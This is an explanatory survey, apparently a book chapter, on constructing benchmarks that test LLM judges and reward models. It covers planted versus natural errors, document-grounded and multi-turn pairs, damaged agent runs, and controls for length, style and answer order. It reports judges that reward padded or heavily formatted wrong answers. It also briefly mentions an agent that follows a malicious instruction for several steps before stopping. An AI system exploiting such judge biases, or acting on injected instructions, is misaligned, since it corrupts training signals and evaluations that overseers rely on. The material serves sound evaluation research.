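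McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained an OpenAI model called CriticGPT to write comments on problems in code. They tested it on two sets of programs that ChatGPT had written. In one set, contractors had inserted subtle bugs and described each one. The contractors were asked to check that a critic model missed each bug at least once in three attempts. In the other set, the bugs were ChatGPT's own, and an earlier rater had given each program a low score because of a clear problem.

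Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on the inserted bugs, but preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones only 62.8% of the time on the natural bugs. A test that used only inserted bugs would therefore have exaggerated the model's advantage over people.

Part of the difference comes from how the team collected the bugs, since neither set was a fair sample of ChatGPT's mistakes. The inserted bugs were harder for people to find and more serious on average, which left the model more room to outperform people. A person had noticed every natural bug, so that set excluded mistakes that people tend to overlook. There were probably many of these. When CriticGPT flagged a problem in answers that a rater had called "flawless", a second look confirmed a serious problem in 24% of cases, although most of those answers were not code.

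Training also contributed, because most of CriticGPT's training examples contained inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues found that it learned not to report many types of error that were rare in those examples. A developer who both trains and tests a judge on inserted errors could miss this problem, because the test would lack the same types of error as the training data.

The team also tested sampled pairs, each made of a passing and a failing ChatGPT solution to a hard competition problem. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution without running the code, and critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help them. A critic can therefore succeed on inserted bugs and fail on sampled ones, but sampling may not be the cause here, because the problems were far harder than ordinary requests.

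Mahmud compared the two kinds of error on the same 42 circuit designs. For each design, the benchmark contains the correct version, a faulty version that a language model wrote while attempting the task, and a copy of the correct version with one planted change, such as a swapped operator. Each of the 12 models reviewed every version, which gives 504 verdicts on each kind of fault. The models missed the natural fault in 28 verdicts (5.6%) and the planted fault in 9 (1.8%). Ten of the 12 models missed more natural faults than planted ones.

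The number of verdicts makes this evidence look stronger than it is, because a few difficult designs could account for many of the 28 misses. Still, the comparison holds the specification and the correct design fixed, unlike RM-Bench or the comparison of JudgEREVA-Standard with JudgeBench. Mahmud suggests that a planted fault is easier to catch because it changes one visible symbol, while a natural one sits in code that a model wrote to look right. The models may also remember the correct designs, which come mostly from a public benchmark that may be in their training data. A model that remembers the original could notice a changed symbol without working out what the circuit does.

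For these reviewers, though, the kind of fault mattered less than their tendency to reject correct designs. They rejected 22% of the correct designs in one condition and 21% in the other, and these wrong rejections far outnumbered the faults they missed. Testing with pairs would partly hide this, because a judge that finds fault with every answer can still rank the better one first.

### Errors that a model believes

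Matching the type of error is not enough to make planted errors realistic. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained three small models on worked solutions to multiplication problems and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. A program inserted errors at random steps, and the models learned to announce and correct each one. The researchers then tested the models on new planted errors and on errors that a model trained only on correct solutions had made on its own.

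| Model and task | Planted errors noticed, % | Natural errors noticed, % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94 | 8 |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100 | 78 |

In multiplication, the planted errors included nearly all of the natural ones. When the team took 100 natural errors from each model and ran the program 10,000 times at the same step, it exactly reproduced 95% to 99% of them. The models had therefore been trained on the right kinds of mistakes but still often failed to detect them.

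One likely reason is that a planted error can fall on a step the model usually gets right, while a natural error falls where the model tends to go wrong. A judge with the same weakness is likely to accept the wrong step. When Qwen2.5 failed to correct a natural multiplication error, it repeated the error in a quarter of cases. The models tested had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were checking work in progress, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about large judges. But the mechanism could affect any judge that shares the generator's weaknesses.

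Asking a language model to imitate natural errors may not work. When Wu and colleagues tried it in early experiments, the models often wrote that they were making a mistake or made implausible mistakes.

The results of *HalluPeer* are more encouraging. It trained a detector, based on Qwen3-32B, entirely on errors planted in peer reviews, then tested it on the 1,161 real reviews. The detector found all 20 genuine errors, though with so few, its true detection rate could be as low as 83%. It also raised false alarms on 22.1% of the sound reviews, or about 250 of them. That is too many for the detector to work unsupervised, but it could reduce the number of reviews that a person has to read. Training on planted errors can evidently carry over to real ones in some tasks.

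Planted errors were easier than natural ones in Mahmud's test, but the contractors' bugs in the OpenAI study were harder for people to find, so these studies don't support a fixed correction, such as subtracting five points from any score on planted errors. The difficulty of planted errors also depends on who or what writes them. When Li and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of GPT-4o to write the errors for 200 questions, every judge's score fell on every type of error, by as much as 40 points on invented facts. GPT-4o had rated the two sets of errors as about equally subtle.

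### Which errors to use

A builder who suspects that a judge has a particular weakness should plant errors. If the judge seems to overlook missing exceptions, the quickest test is to delete exceptions from good answers, leave everything else unchanged, and count how often the judge notices. The results show whether the weakness exists and which changes trigger it, but not how often the judge will fail in use, because the builder decided how many such errors to include and how subtle to make them.

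To estimate how well a judge will perform in use, a builder should sample errors from the models whose answers it will assess, on the prompts it will receive. Even 100 sampled pairs are useful, because a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Where there is no answer key, experts have to find the errors, and paying them to label a small sample may be more useful than planting thousands of errors that may not be realistic. The estimate applies only to those models and subjects, so the builder needs to repeat it when the models change.

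When a decision depends on the result, such as which judge will supply rewards in training, the builder should use both model errors and inserted errors, preferably on the same questions. For each question that a model sometimes gets wrong, the builder can pair the right answer once with the model's own wrong answer and once with a copy of the right answer that has an error inserted. Subject matter then can't explain a difference between a judge's two scores, although length and style still might. The builder should report the scores separately, since an average would hide that a judge catches inserted errors but misses model errors. If different judges score best on the two sets, the builder should usually choose the one that does better on model errors, and can use the inserted errors to see which mistakes that judge is likely to miss.

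## Building pairs from conversations, source documents and agent runs

Almost every pair discussed so far has a short prompt and two answers that a judge can assess without other material. Developers also use judges on longer material, such as answers based on a supplied document, conversations of several turns, and agent runs, which are records of the steps an AI system took on a task. Two agent runs can differ in one serious way and dozens of harmless ones. The builder then has more trouble justifying a gold label, and a judge can more easily pick the better run without noticing what was wrong with the other.

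### Answers that depend on a document

Adding a source document to the prompt can reverse a pair's gold label. When the question is whether 1900 was a leap year, "Yes, because 1900 is divisible by 4, and every year divisible by 4 is a leap year" is normally the worse answer. It becomes the right answer if the prompt asks about Russia and includes a page on the Julian calendar, which Russia used until 1918 and in which every fourth year is a leap year. If the page is about Russian railways instead, the better answer is that the page doesn't contain the information.

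*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces ContextualJudgeBench, which tests judges on such cases. Its 2,000 pairs are based on 1,537 documents and cover question answering and summaries. Judges must apply four criteria in a fixed order. If one answer declines for lack of information, the judge decides whether declining was right. If neither declines, the judge prefers the answer whose facts all come from the document (faithfulness), then the one that covers more of what the user needs (completeness), then the one with less unneeded material (conciseness).

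The pairs fall into eight groups of about 250. For some, the team took older datasets of human-rated answers and paired answers to the same prompt that had clearly different ratings. For others, a language model wrote a bad answer or edited a good one. To make an answer less complete, for example, the model left out some cited passages and expanded on others to keep the length similar.

The table gives both-order accuracy in percent, where guessing gives 25%. OpenAI's o1 did best of the 20 models tested. Each judge received either the full order of criteria or only the criterion that separated the two answers:

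| Group | Source of the pairs | o1, full order | o1, one criterion | Llama-3.1-8B, full order | Llama-3.1-8B, one criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, answerable question | Model | 96.0 | 94.8 | 28.0 | 0.0 |
| Refusal, unanswerable question | Model | 48.4 | 47.2 | 43.2 | 93.6 |
| Faithfulness, questions | Both | 84.4 | 85.2 | 34.8 | 30.8 |
| Faithfulness, summaries | People | 59.2 | 61.2 | 34.8 | 35.6 |
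| Completeness, questions | Both | 48.4 | 50.0 | 23.2 | 27.2 |
| Completeness, summaries | People | 63.7 | 64.5 | 41.0 | 48.2 |
| Conciseness, questions | Both | 15.3 | 64.3 | 11.4 | 56.1 |
| Conciseness, summaries | People | 27.0 | 37.3 | 21.3 | 49.6 |
| Average | | 55.3 | 63.1 | 29.7 | 42.7 |

The o1 model scored lowest on conciseness in question answering, where the worse answers averaged 281 tokens and the better ones 116. Its score rose by 49 points when the prompt mentioned only conciseness, so it could usually recognise the shorter answer as more concise. Some of these labels are also debatable. A model wrote many of the worse answers by inserting quotations from the document, and a judge could reasonably count these as useful detail, since the criteria rank completeness above conciseness.

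The rise in Llama-3.1-8B's score on unanswerable questions is misleading. When its prompt mentioned only refusals, the model chose the refusal almost every time, which was right for unanswerable questions and wrong for answerable ones. An average of the two groups would have risen from 35.6% to 46.8%, suggesting that the model had improved. A builder who includes refusals therefore needs pairs for both answerable and unanswerable questions, scored separately.

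Xu and colleagues checked whether people share their order of criteria by looking at 411 older pairs of summaries. In 94% of them, the summary that people preferred was at least as factual as the other, but 301 of the pairs met this condition automatically because their two summaries were equally factual. In the remaining 110, people preferred the more factual summary only about 77% of the time. The order is a reasonable convention, but a judge would not necessarily adopt it without being told.

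The 55% result is a poor guide to current judges, because o1 dates from 2024. Later work has raised the scores of reward models. Coman (2025), in *RAGferee*, trained reward models with 7 to 24 billion parameters on about 4,000 pairs of document-based answers, and these beat general reward models with over 70 billion parameters by 15.5 points. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, found that most of 14 open models scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. But they compared the probability each model assigned to each whole answer, which favors short answers, rather than asking the models for a verdict. The same models might do better as prompted judges.

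Franzone and colleagues also label pairs by changing the document and letting the models make their own mistakes. They gave four models 100 questions on criminal law, each with ten passages that either included the one with the answer or didn't. When that passage was missing, declining to answer counted as better than attempting to. When it was present, a language model labeled the answers by nearly the same criteria as ContextualJudgeBench, with correctness in place of conciseness. The method fails if one of the other passages also contains the answer, so the team excluded every other passage from the same part of the source book as the answer.

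### One flawed turn in a conversation

In a conversation, an answer can be wrong because of something said several turns earlier. Suppose a user begins by limiting the conversation to dates in the Russian calendar, and in the fourth turn the assistant explains that 1900 was not a leap year. The explanation is well written and correct for the Gregorian calendar, but Russia still used the Julian calendar then, and 1900 was a leap year in it. A judge who reads only the fourth turn will find nothing wrong with it.

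Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, generate pairs of this kind. GPT-5.5 writes two conversations about the same machine-learning paper, biomedical text or company report. One has no clear flaw. In the other, exactly one of the assistant's turns has one of seven faults:

- contradicting an earlier turn
- evading the question
- burying the answer in a muddled order
- making up an answer that the document does not contain
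- forgetting an instruction
- answering an ambiguous question without asking what it means
- refusing a question that the document answers

GPT-5.5 writes the two conversations separately rather than as a minimal pair, so that a judge can't find the flaw just by comparing them. But this means an ambiguous question, for example, could appear only in the flawed conversation, and a judge could then treat ambiguous questions as a sign of the worse conversation. The better conversation therefore includes a similar situation, handled well.

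Writing the two conversations separately also introduces other differences. In one published pair, the last answer in the better conversation is about twice as long as the last answer in the flawed one and much more detailed, although neither answer is supposed to contain the flaw. A judge could choose correctly just by favoring detail.

GPT-5.5 then makes three checks, knowing which flaw each pair should contain. They reduced 1,200 candidate pairs to 821:

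| Check | What GPT-5.5 examines | Pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Whether the plans could produce natural conversations with the intended flaw | 6 |
| Adherence | Whether one conversation is clean and the other has the flaw in the planned turn only | 163 |
| Grounding | Whether the document supports every factual claim outside the flawed turn | 210 |

Of the 163 pairs that failed the adherence check, 130 were meant to have a muddled answer. GPT-5.5 had to present the right facts in an unhelpful order, but the answer it wrote was often still clear. Confirming that an answer is muddled is also much harder than confirming that it contains a refusal or an invented fact.

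The team then removed 118 pairs on which all the judges succeeded or all failed, leaving 703. Team members read 120 of these and found 17 (14%) ambiguous or wrongly labeled. Tang and colleagues describe the 120 once as a random sample and once as pairs already suspected of being faulty, so 14% may overstate the problem. It could also be too low, because the readers could see the intended label, which may have made them more likely to accept it. Eleven of the 17 involved a failure to ask for clarification. This fault needs more careful checking than the others because people can reasonably disagree about whether a question is ambiguous enough to need clarification.

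### Naming the turn and the fault

A judge can choose the better answer for the wrong reason. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the explanations that six judges gave for their correct verdicts and decide whether each choice was based on the intended criterion. When only the verdicts that passed this check counted as correct, accuracy fell by about 20 points on average. However, GPT-4o may have misread some explanations, and a judge's explanation may not reflect what determined its verdict.

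Tang and colleagues use a test that a program can score. A judge gets credit only if it names the better conversation, the faulty turn in the other one and the kind of fault. If each conversation has five turns, a judge that guesses all three succeeds with probability

1/2 × 1/5 × 1/7 = 1/70, or about 1.4%

If a judge only had to pick the better conversation, guessing would succeed 50% of the time. A judge that recognizes the better conversation but guesses the reason succeeds on 1 pair in 35, or 2.9%, and one that guesses both succeeds on 1.4%. Exploiting patterns in the pairs can raise these rates a little. For example, unnecessary refusals are the fault in 21% of the final 652 pairs, so a judge that guesses both can reach about 2.1% by always naming that fault.

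The stricter requirement reveals mistakes that the verdict alone doesn't. In a pair based on a 2010 report by the agricultural company Monsanto, 17 of 21 judges chose the better conversation, but only 13 also found the faulty turn. The requirement can also be too strict. In another pair, the assistant wrongly claims that a document doesn't contain the answer. The small model gpt-oss-20b found the faulty turn but got no credit because it called the fault an evasion, which is a defensible description of an assistant failing to answer the question.

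Tang and colleagues report results as Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess. They rate judges and pairs together, so that a judge has an even chance on a pair with the same rating and odds of ten to one on a pair rated 400 points lower. The typical pair with a made-up answer has a rating of 849, and the typical pair with a missing request for clarification has 1,525. These ratings imply the following success rates for seven of the 21 judges:

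| Judge | Rating | Made-up answer, % | No request for clarification, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,959 | 100 | 92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,867 | 100 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,706 | 99 | 74 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1,695 | 99 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,510 | 98 | 48 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 867 | 53 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 762 | 38 | 1 |

The ratings separate the judges much more widely than most scores on single answers. Opus 4.7 ranks well below the cheaper Sonnet 4.6, and four revised prompts did not close the gap. But GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations, which seems to have affected some of the ratings. When Opus 4.7 wrote a smaller set of conversations, Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third and GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh, while the order of the other 19 judges hardly changed.

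Dropping the requirement to name the kind of fault also left the ranking of judges almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.968. Asking for the kind of fault is therefore more useful for diagnosing a judge than for ranking it. For instance, the weakest judges described many different kinds of fault as evasion. The test is easier than ordinary use in one respect, because the prompt lists the seven faults and reveals that the worse conversation has exactly one bad turn. In ordinary use, a judge has to consider that both conversations may be flawed, or neither.

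A benchmark can also test whether a judge can locate an error in a single response, without a pair. In ProcessBench, a model has to find the faulty step in a mathematical solution. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) reports a score of 61.9 out of 100 for GPT-4o and 84.6 for GPT-5. GPT-5 still had difficulty with harder mathematics, scoring 91.4 on school problems but 76.9 on the hardest competition problems.

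### Automatic damage in several languages

*BabelJudge* damages its reference answers with five functions, which cut off the end of an answer, shuffle its sentences, change numbers, delete words that look like names, or repeat sentences to make it longer. It uses the same functions for every language. In the published test, one small judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared damaged and original answers in four languages. Excluding ties, the judge preferred the original in 83.5% of verdicts in Hindi, 81.5% in English, 77.0% in Arabic and 66.0% in Swahili.

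The Swahili result is worrying, since the judge gave the same verdict in both orders on only 48% of pairs. But each language had only ten reference answers, so a few unusual ones could shift its score. *BabelJudge* also combines accuracy and several biases into a reliability score, and describes Swahili as 23 points below Hindi. The scores it reports, 0.714 for Hindi and 0.550 for Swahili, are 16 points apart, a difference equal to 23% of the Hindi score.

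*BabelJudge* calls its labels valid by construction if the damage makes the answer worse. Some of the damage functions may not do that to the leap-year answer "No, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400." Changing 400 to another number usually makes the answer worse. Shuffling the sentences does nothing, because there is only one. Deleting capitalized words removes only "No", and most readers would still understand the answer.

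Hindi and Arabic have no capital letters, so a function that looks for capitals may leave an answer unchanged. The gold label would then favor one of two identical texts. A judge that always picked the first answer would be right in one order and wrong in the other, so it would look both inaccurate and inconsistent. Identical pairs can't explain the low score in Swahili, which uses the Latin alphabet, but they could distort comparisons between languages. A program can remove them, and someone who speaks the language should read a sample of the remaining pairs.

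### Which single-answer methods carry over

Off-instruction answers also work well in longer material. A builder can put the instruction in an early turn and write a later assistant turn that breaks it, so the judge also has to keep track of the instruction across turns.

Planting an error works if nothing later depends on the part that changes, such as the last turn of a conversation or an agent's final report. An error in the middle is harder to plant convincingly. *BabelJudge* defines nine ways to damage an agent run, including swapping tools, inventing a tool call and removing a step, but reports no judge scores for them. Another of the nine is to alter an argument in a tool call, for example by reversing its letters. In the paper's example run, the agent asks a weather tool about Paris and gets 15°C. If the builder changes "Paris" to "siraP" and leaves the result alone, the record shows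 the tool returning a temperature for "siraP". That would probably never happen, and a judge can spot the mismatch without understanding the task. It is safer to make the change and then let the agent continue from that step. The agent may notice the problem and recover, so the builder must check how the new run ends before labeling it.

Some of the nine changes may do no harm, because a run can work just as well without one of its steps and a tool may ignore an extra argument. Changing a tool's result is a more basic mistake if the agent then reports the changed result faithfully, because the agent has done nothing wrong.

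Sampling also works for agent runs when a program can check the outcome. The builder runs an agent several times on the same task and pairs a success with a failure. However, the final state may not show how the agent reached it. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) gives the example of an agent that refuses a malicious instruction at once and another that follows it for several steps, perhaps opening a sensitive page, before stopping. Both leave the task undone, but the early refusal is safer. The gold label for such a pair has to reflect the steps as well as the outcome.

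A person or a model then has to read the runs. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) has three language models score each run from 1 to 5 and sends runs with large disagreements for further review. It discards cases that remain ambiguous and keeps a pair only if another model confirms the label by comparing the two runs directly. When human annotators checked the labels, agreement was good, with kappa values between 0.71 and 0.86 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But discarding cases the models could not settle may remove some of the hardest valid pairs. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) instead compares judges with human annotations, as the earlier AgentRewardBench did. This takes more work but doesn't limit the test to cases that language models can already resolve.

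Scores on single answers are a poor substitute for such tests. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* also reports both-order accuracy on When2Call, a set of pairs about tool use. The judge RM-R1-14B scored 46.9% on JudgeBench but 19.9% on When2Call, which is below chance. GPT-5 scored 84.9% and 75.8% respectively. FARE-8B, a small judge trained on several kinds of evaluation, scored 55.7% on JudgeBench but 80.3% on When2Call, higher than GPT-5.

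## Controlling for length, formatting and order

A judge that misses errors and a judge that prefers long answers can get the same score, as the results on missing conditions in JudgEREVA-Standard showed. To tell them apart, a benchmark builder has to control the length, formatting and order of the two answers.

The builder can either remove a surface difference between the answers or make it favor the worse one. Suppose the leap-year prompt no longer asks for one sentence. If both answers are a single plain sentence, a judge has to apply the calendar rule to prefer "No" to "Yes". If the "Yes" answer is an essay with headings and bullet points, the judge must also choose the correct answer despite the essay's better presentation. A judge that fails on the two plain sentences probably can't apply the rule, while one that fails only against the essay can apply it but gives more weight to presentation.

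If the worse answer in every pair is longer or more heavily formatted, a judge can score well without reading, just by preferring the shorter or plainer answer, as already seen in LLMBar's Neighbor pairs. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) found in *Opening LLM Judges* that always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9% across all of LLMBar's adversarial pairs, more than GPT-4 scored with a plain prompt in 2023. The 50 open-weight judges they tested averaged only 45.6%, so most of them leaned toward the longer answer.

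A judge's consistent preference for longer answers can raise or lower its score, depending on the data. Cao and colleagues found that choosing the more verbose answer matches 79% of the labels in one of their sources, Nectar, but only 27% in another, PPE Best-of-K. The benchmark builder therefore needs the worse answer to be longer in about half of the pairs, or several versions of each pair.

### Nine comparisons for each prompt

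Liu and colleagues took the second approach in RM-Bench, their benchmark for reward models. It has 1,327 prompts on chat, safety, mathematics and code, each with a better and a worse answer. Most of the answers come from GPT-4o, which by default writes long answers with Markdown formatting such as headings, lists and bold text. GPT-4o then wrote two more versions of each answer, a plain-text version with the same content and a summary.

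With three versions of each answer, every prompt yields nine comparisons:

| Better answer | Worse answer short | Worse answer detailed | Worse answer detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed, with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The better answer has the richer style in easy comparisons, the same style as the worse answer in normal ones, and the plainer style in hard ones. The score for each difficulty level is the average accuracy over three cells.

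A judge that always chose the richer style would score 100% on easy pairs, 0% on hard pairs, and about 50% on normal pairs, where it has to guess, which averages to about 50% overall. A judge that ignored style would score roughly the same on all three. The gap between easy and hard accuracy therefore measures how much style sways a judge, and normal accuracy best shows whether the judge can find the error.

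Adding one clause to a wrong answer can make a reward model score it above the correct one. In one example, the prompt is about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box is both alive and dead until someone looks. The correct answer is that it illustrates quantum superposition, and the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave this answer 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", a different phenomenon, makes the answer wrong but lowered the reward only to 4.47. Adding a final clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its reward to 4.66.

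Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 0.18 gives the longer wrong answer a 54% chance of being preferred to the correct one. The two rewards are close, but the benchmark counts only which is higher, so a small bonus for length is enough to reverse the result. This happens most often when the error lowers the reward only slightly, as it did here.

The leading reward model of 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on easy pairs, 74.7% on normal pairs and 46.6% on hard pairs. Liu and colleagues stress that the last figure is below the 50% expected from guessing. The model was right about three times in four when the styles matched, so it could often tell which answer was correct, but a richer style frequently outweighed correctness. The effect was strongest in mathematics and code, where its accuracy on hard pairs was 28.4% and 30.7%.

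A judge biased toward plain answers can look resistant to style if only its hard accuracy is considered. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 69.4% on hard, the best of the top 20 models, but 57.5% on easy and 67.6% on normal. It seems to have preferred plainer answers, which helped on hard pairs, where the worse answer was the more elaborate one, and hurt on easy pairs, where the styles were reversed.

The difference in style within hard pairs also varies by subject. In chat, a correct answer of about 40 tokens may be paired with a wrong one of about 400. In mathematics, the short version still averages 319 tokens and the detailed one about 500, because there is a limit to how much a solution can be shortened. The hard scores for the two subjects are therefore not directly comparable.

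### RM-Bench scores since 2024

The best reward models have almost closed the gap between easy and hard. The table compares the 2024 leader with three models from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) and with small models from Miao, Liang and Du (2026), in *AdaJudge*, who changed how a reward model combines information from different parts of an answer. All figures are percentages:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
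|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |
| Qwen3-8B with AdaJudge | 93.5 | 76.8 | 43.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, standard method | 79.1 | 60.2 | 34.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini with AdaJudge | 92.2 | 66.0 | 21.1 |

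The gap between easy and hard was 42 points for the 2024 leader and is 4 points for the best model here. Even the smallest model in the Skywork series, with 0.6 billion parameters, beats the 2024 leader on all three measures. But style still affects the scores of reward models trained on less data. Qwen3-8B with AdaJudge, for example, is more than 50 points worse on hard than on easy.

Prompted judges also do well overall. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 91.5% for a judge built on Qwen3.5-27B, but an overall score does not show how a judge handles style. AdaJudge raised Phi-3.5-mini's overall score from 58.0% to 59.8%, but the model's hard accuracy fell by almost 14 points while its easy accuracy rose by 13. The AdaJudge version therefore relies on style much more than the original.

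*Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a training method meant to make a reward model less biased. Applied to a model based on Gemma 2 9B, it raised hard accuracy from 42.4% to 52.6% and lowered easy accuracy from 87.6% to 82.0%. Normal accuracy barely changed, from 70.6% to 71.2%. The method weakened the model's preference for style without making it much better at finding errors. A developer may want that result, but the hard score alone would have made the model look better at finding errors.

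### Rewriting and padding

Li and colleagues used fewer versions in JudgEREVA-Standard, where each worse answer contains one planted error. Each pair has a plain, a polished and a padded version. For the polished version, GPT-4o makes the wording more formal and authoritative, but it must keep the facts unchanged and the length within 20% of the original. For the padded version, GPT-4o expands only the worse answer to about twice its length and keeps the error. A program measures the padded answer, and GPT-4o tries again if the answer is less than 1.7 or more than 2.3 times its original length.

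Length affected the judges much more than polish did. Llama-3.3-70B judged both the plain and polished versions correctly for 95% of pairs, but both the plain and padded versions for only 64%. GPT-4o's figures were 90% and 62%. However, polishing applies to both answers and so tests whether new wording changes the verdict, while padding tests whether a judge still picks the better answer when the worse one is given an advantage. A fair comparison would require polishing only the worse answer.

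Padding only the worse answer also has the drawback described above, because a judge that always picks the shorter answer gets every padded pair right. Requiring the judge to get the plain version right too catches some of these judges, but not on pairs where the planted error already makes the worse answer longer, as an invented claim often does. Adding a fourth version that pads only the better answer would solve this, because a judge that always picks the shorter answer, or always the longer one, would fail one of the two padded versions.

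Rewriting is safe only when the gold label doesn't depend on what the rewriting changes. In a human-preference pair, people may have chosen one answer because it was better organised or more pleasant to read. If a model then rewrites both answers in the same style, it may remove the reason for the choice but leave the label in place. Suppose a reader preferred one of two correct explanations of leap years because it used bullet points. Once both are plain paragraphs, neither is better, and the label is no longer justified. Li and colleagues therefore rewrote existing pairs only from JudgeBench, where both answers come from the same model and the label depends on correctness, which a change of style doesn't affect.

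Even a label based on correctness can change if the prompt restricts the form of the answer. The original leap-year prompt asks for one sentence. Padding the false "Yes" answer to three sentences would give it a second fault, and a judge could reject it by counting sentences. Padding the correct answer would be worse because each answer would then have one fault, and the label would depend on which fault matters more. The builder should leave such prompts out or keep the padding within their limits.

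A rewriting model can also correct the error, soften it or add a new one. A summary is especially risky because it may drop the sentence that contains the error. Someone therefore has to check every version of an answer.

### BiasScope's length test

Rewriting an answer to make it more tempting usually makes it longer, so a benchmark builder may not know whether the judge erred because of the added length or the intended change. In *BiasScope*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects. Their system looks for biases that nobody has listed in advance. A large model rewrites worse answers to exploit a suspected bias, such as a preference for novel information, and the system keeps that suspected bias if the judge then makes more mistakes.

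To test whether length explained the extra mistakes, they cut the rewritten answers to about their original length. They also padded the same answers purely for length and cut those too. The table gives each judge's error rate, with the average length of the worse answer in tokens:

| Worse answer | Llama-3.1-8B, error % | Length | Mistral-7B, error % | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.9 | 183 | 34.7 | 210 |
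| Biased rewriting | 46.4 | 241 | 54.7 | 276 |
| Biased rewriting, cut | 27.9 | 170 | 36.1 | 196 |
| Padded for length | 58.5 | 375 | 65.7 | 426 |
| Padded for length, cut | 24.6 | 175 | 29.9 | 199 |

Cutting the text removed most of the extra error caused by the biased rewriting, and the remaining effect is small. For Llama, the rewriting added 21.5 points of error, of which 3.0 remained after cutting. For Mistral, it added 20.0 points, of which 1.4 remained. Lai and colleagues correctly conclude that the extra mistakes are not merely a result of length, because the error rate after cutting is still above the original.

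This doesn't prove that length caused the rest, because cutting an answer also removes content, including any tempting material near the end. An answer that stops in the middle is also less attractive, which probably explains why Mistral made fewer mistakes on the padded answers after cutting than on the originals. Comparing the two kinds of cut answer with each other is therefore fairer, and it shows that the biased rewriting adds 3.3 points of error for Llama and 6.2 for Mistral.

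The team ran this test on RewardBench rather than JudgeBench because many JudgeBench answers end with the result that makes them right or wrong, so cutting them could seriously distort the judges' verdicts. A better method for such pairs is to control length during the rewriting, or to lengthen the better answer with neutral material until the two match. In JudgeBench-Pro, a harder set the team built with the same system, the rewritten worse answers are only 8.4% longer than the originals.

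### What the order of the answers does to a score

Order is the easiest surface difference to control, because the builder can swap the two answers without rewriting anything, but it is also easy to forget. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026, *JudgeSense*) withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark, partly because it put the correct answer first in every pair, so a judge that always replied "A" would have had a perfect score. JudgEREVA-Standard also stores the better answer as "A" in every record. The original study avoided the problem by showing each pair in both orders, but anyone who reuses the file without swapping the answers will have the same problem.

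Controlling for order is most important for hard pairs. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a study of twelve judges and more than 100,000 judgments, which found that order has the most effect when the two answers are close in quality.

Once a judge has seen each pair in both orders, its averaged accuracy and its both-order accuracy can differ widely. Consider 100 pairs and several imaginary judges:

| Judge | Averaged accuracy, % | Both-order accuracy, % |
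|---|---|---|
| Guesses separately each time | 50 | 25 |
| Always picks the first answer | 50 | 0 |
| Guesses once and keeps to that answer | 50 | 50 |
| Knows 60 pairs, guesses separately on the rest | 80 | 70 |
| Knows 60 pairs, picks the first answer on the rest | 80 | 60 |
| Knows 60 pairs, guesses once on each of the rest | 80 | 80 |

Take the fourth judge. It gets 60 pairs right in both orders. On the other 40 it is right half the time in each order, which adds 20 points to its averaged accuracy. It is right in both orders on only a quarter of them, which adds 10 points to its both-order accuracy. More generally, if a judge knows a share k of the pairs and guesses separately on the rest, then

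averaged accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2

both-order accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4

The last three judges are equally able to tell which response is better, and they have the same averaged accuracy. Their both-order accuracy ranges from 60% to 80%, depending on how they choose when they can't tell. Both-order accuracy is still useful to a developer who wants verdicts that don't depend on order, but a single both-order score doesn't separate a judge's ability from its consistency.

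Tan and colleagues took 50% as the chance level and described GPT-4o's 50.9% on JudgeBench as no better than random guessing. The both-order score doesn't show whether GPT-4o guessed separately in each order or repeated the same guess. If it guessed separately, a score of 50.9% means that it could identify the correct answer in about 34% of pairs, and its accuracy averaged over the two orders would have been about 67%. With the fuller prompt, which raised the score to 56.6%, it could have identified about 42%. If it repeated its guesses, it could identify almost none of the correct answers in the first test.

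Later results suggest that GPT-4o was a weak judge but was not guessing. When Li and colleagues tested it on JudgeBench with their own prompt, its both-order accuracy was 51.1%, almost the same as before. Its averaged accuracy was 60.7% on the knowledge pairs and 62.8% on the reasoning pairs. A judge that guesses has an expected averaged accuracy of 50%, however it guesses, and both figures exceed this by more than the margin of error.

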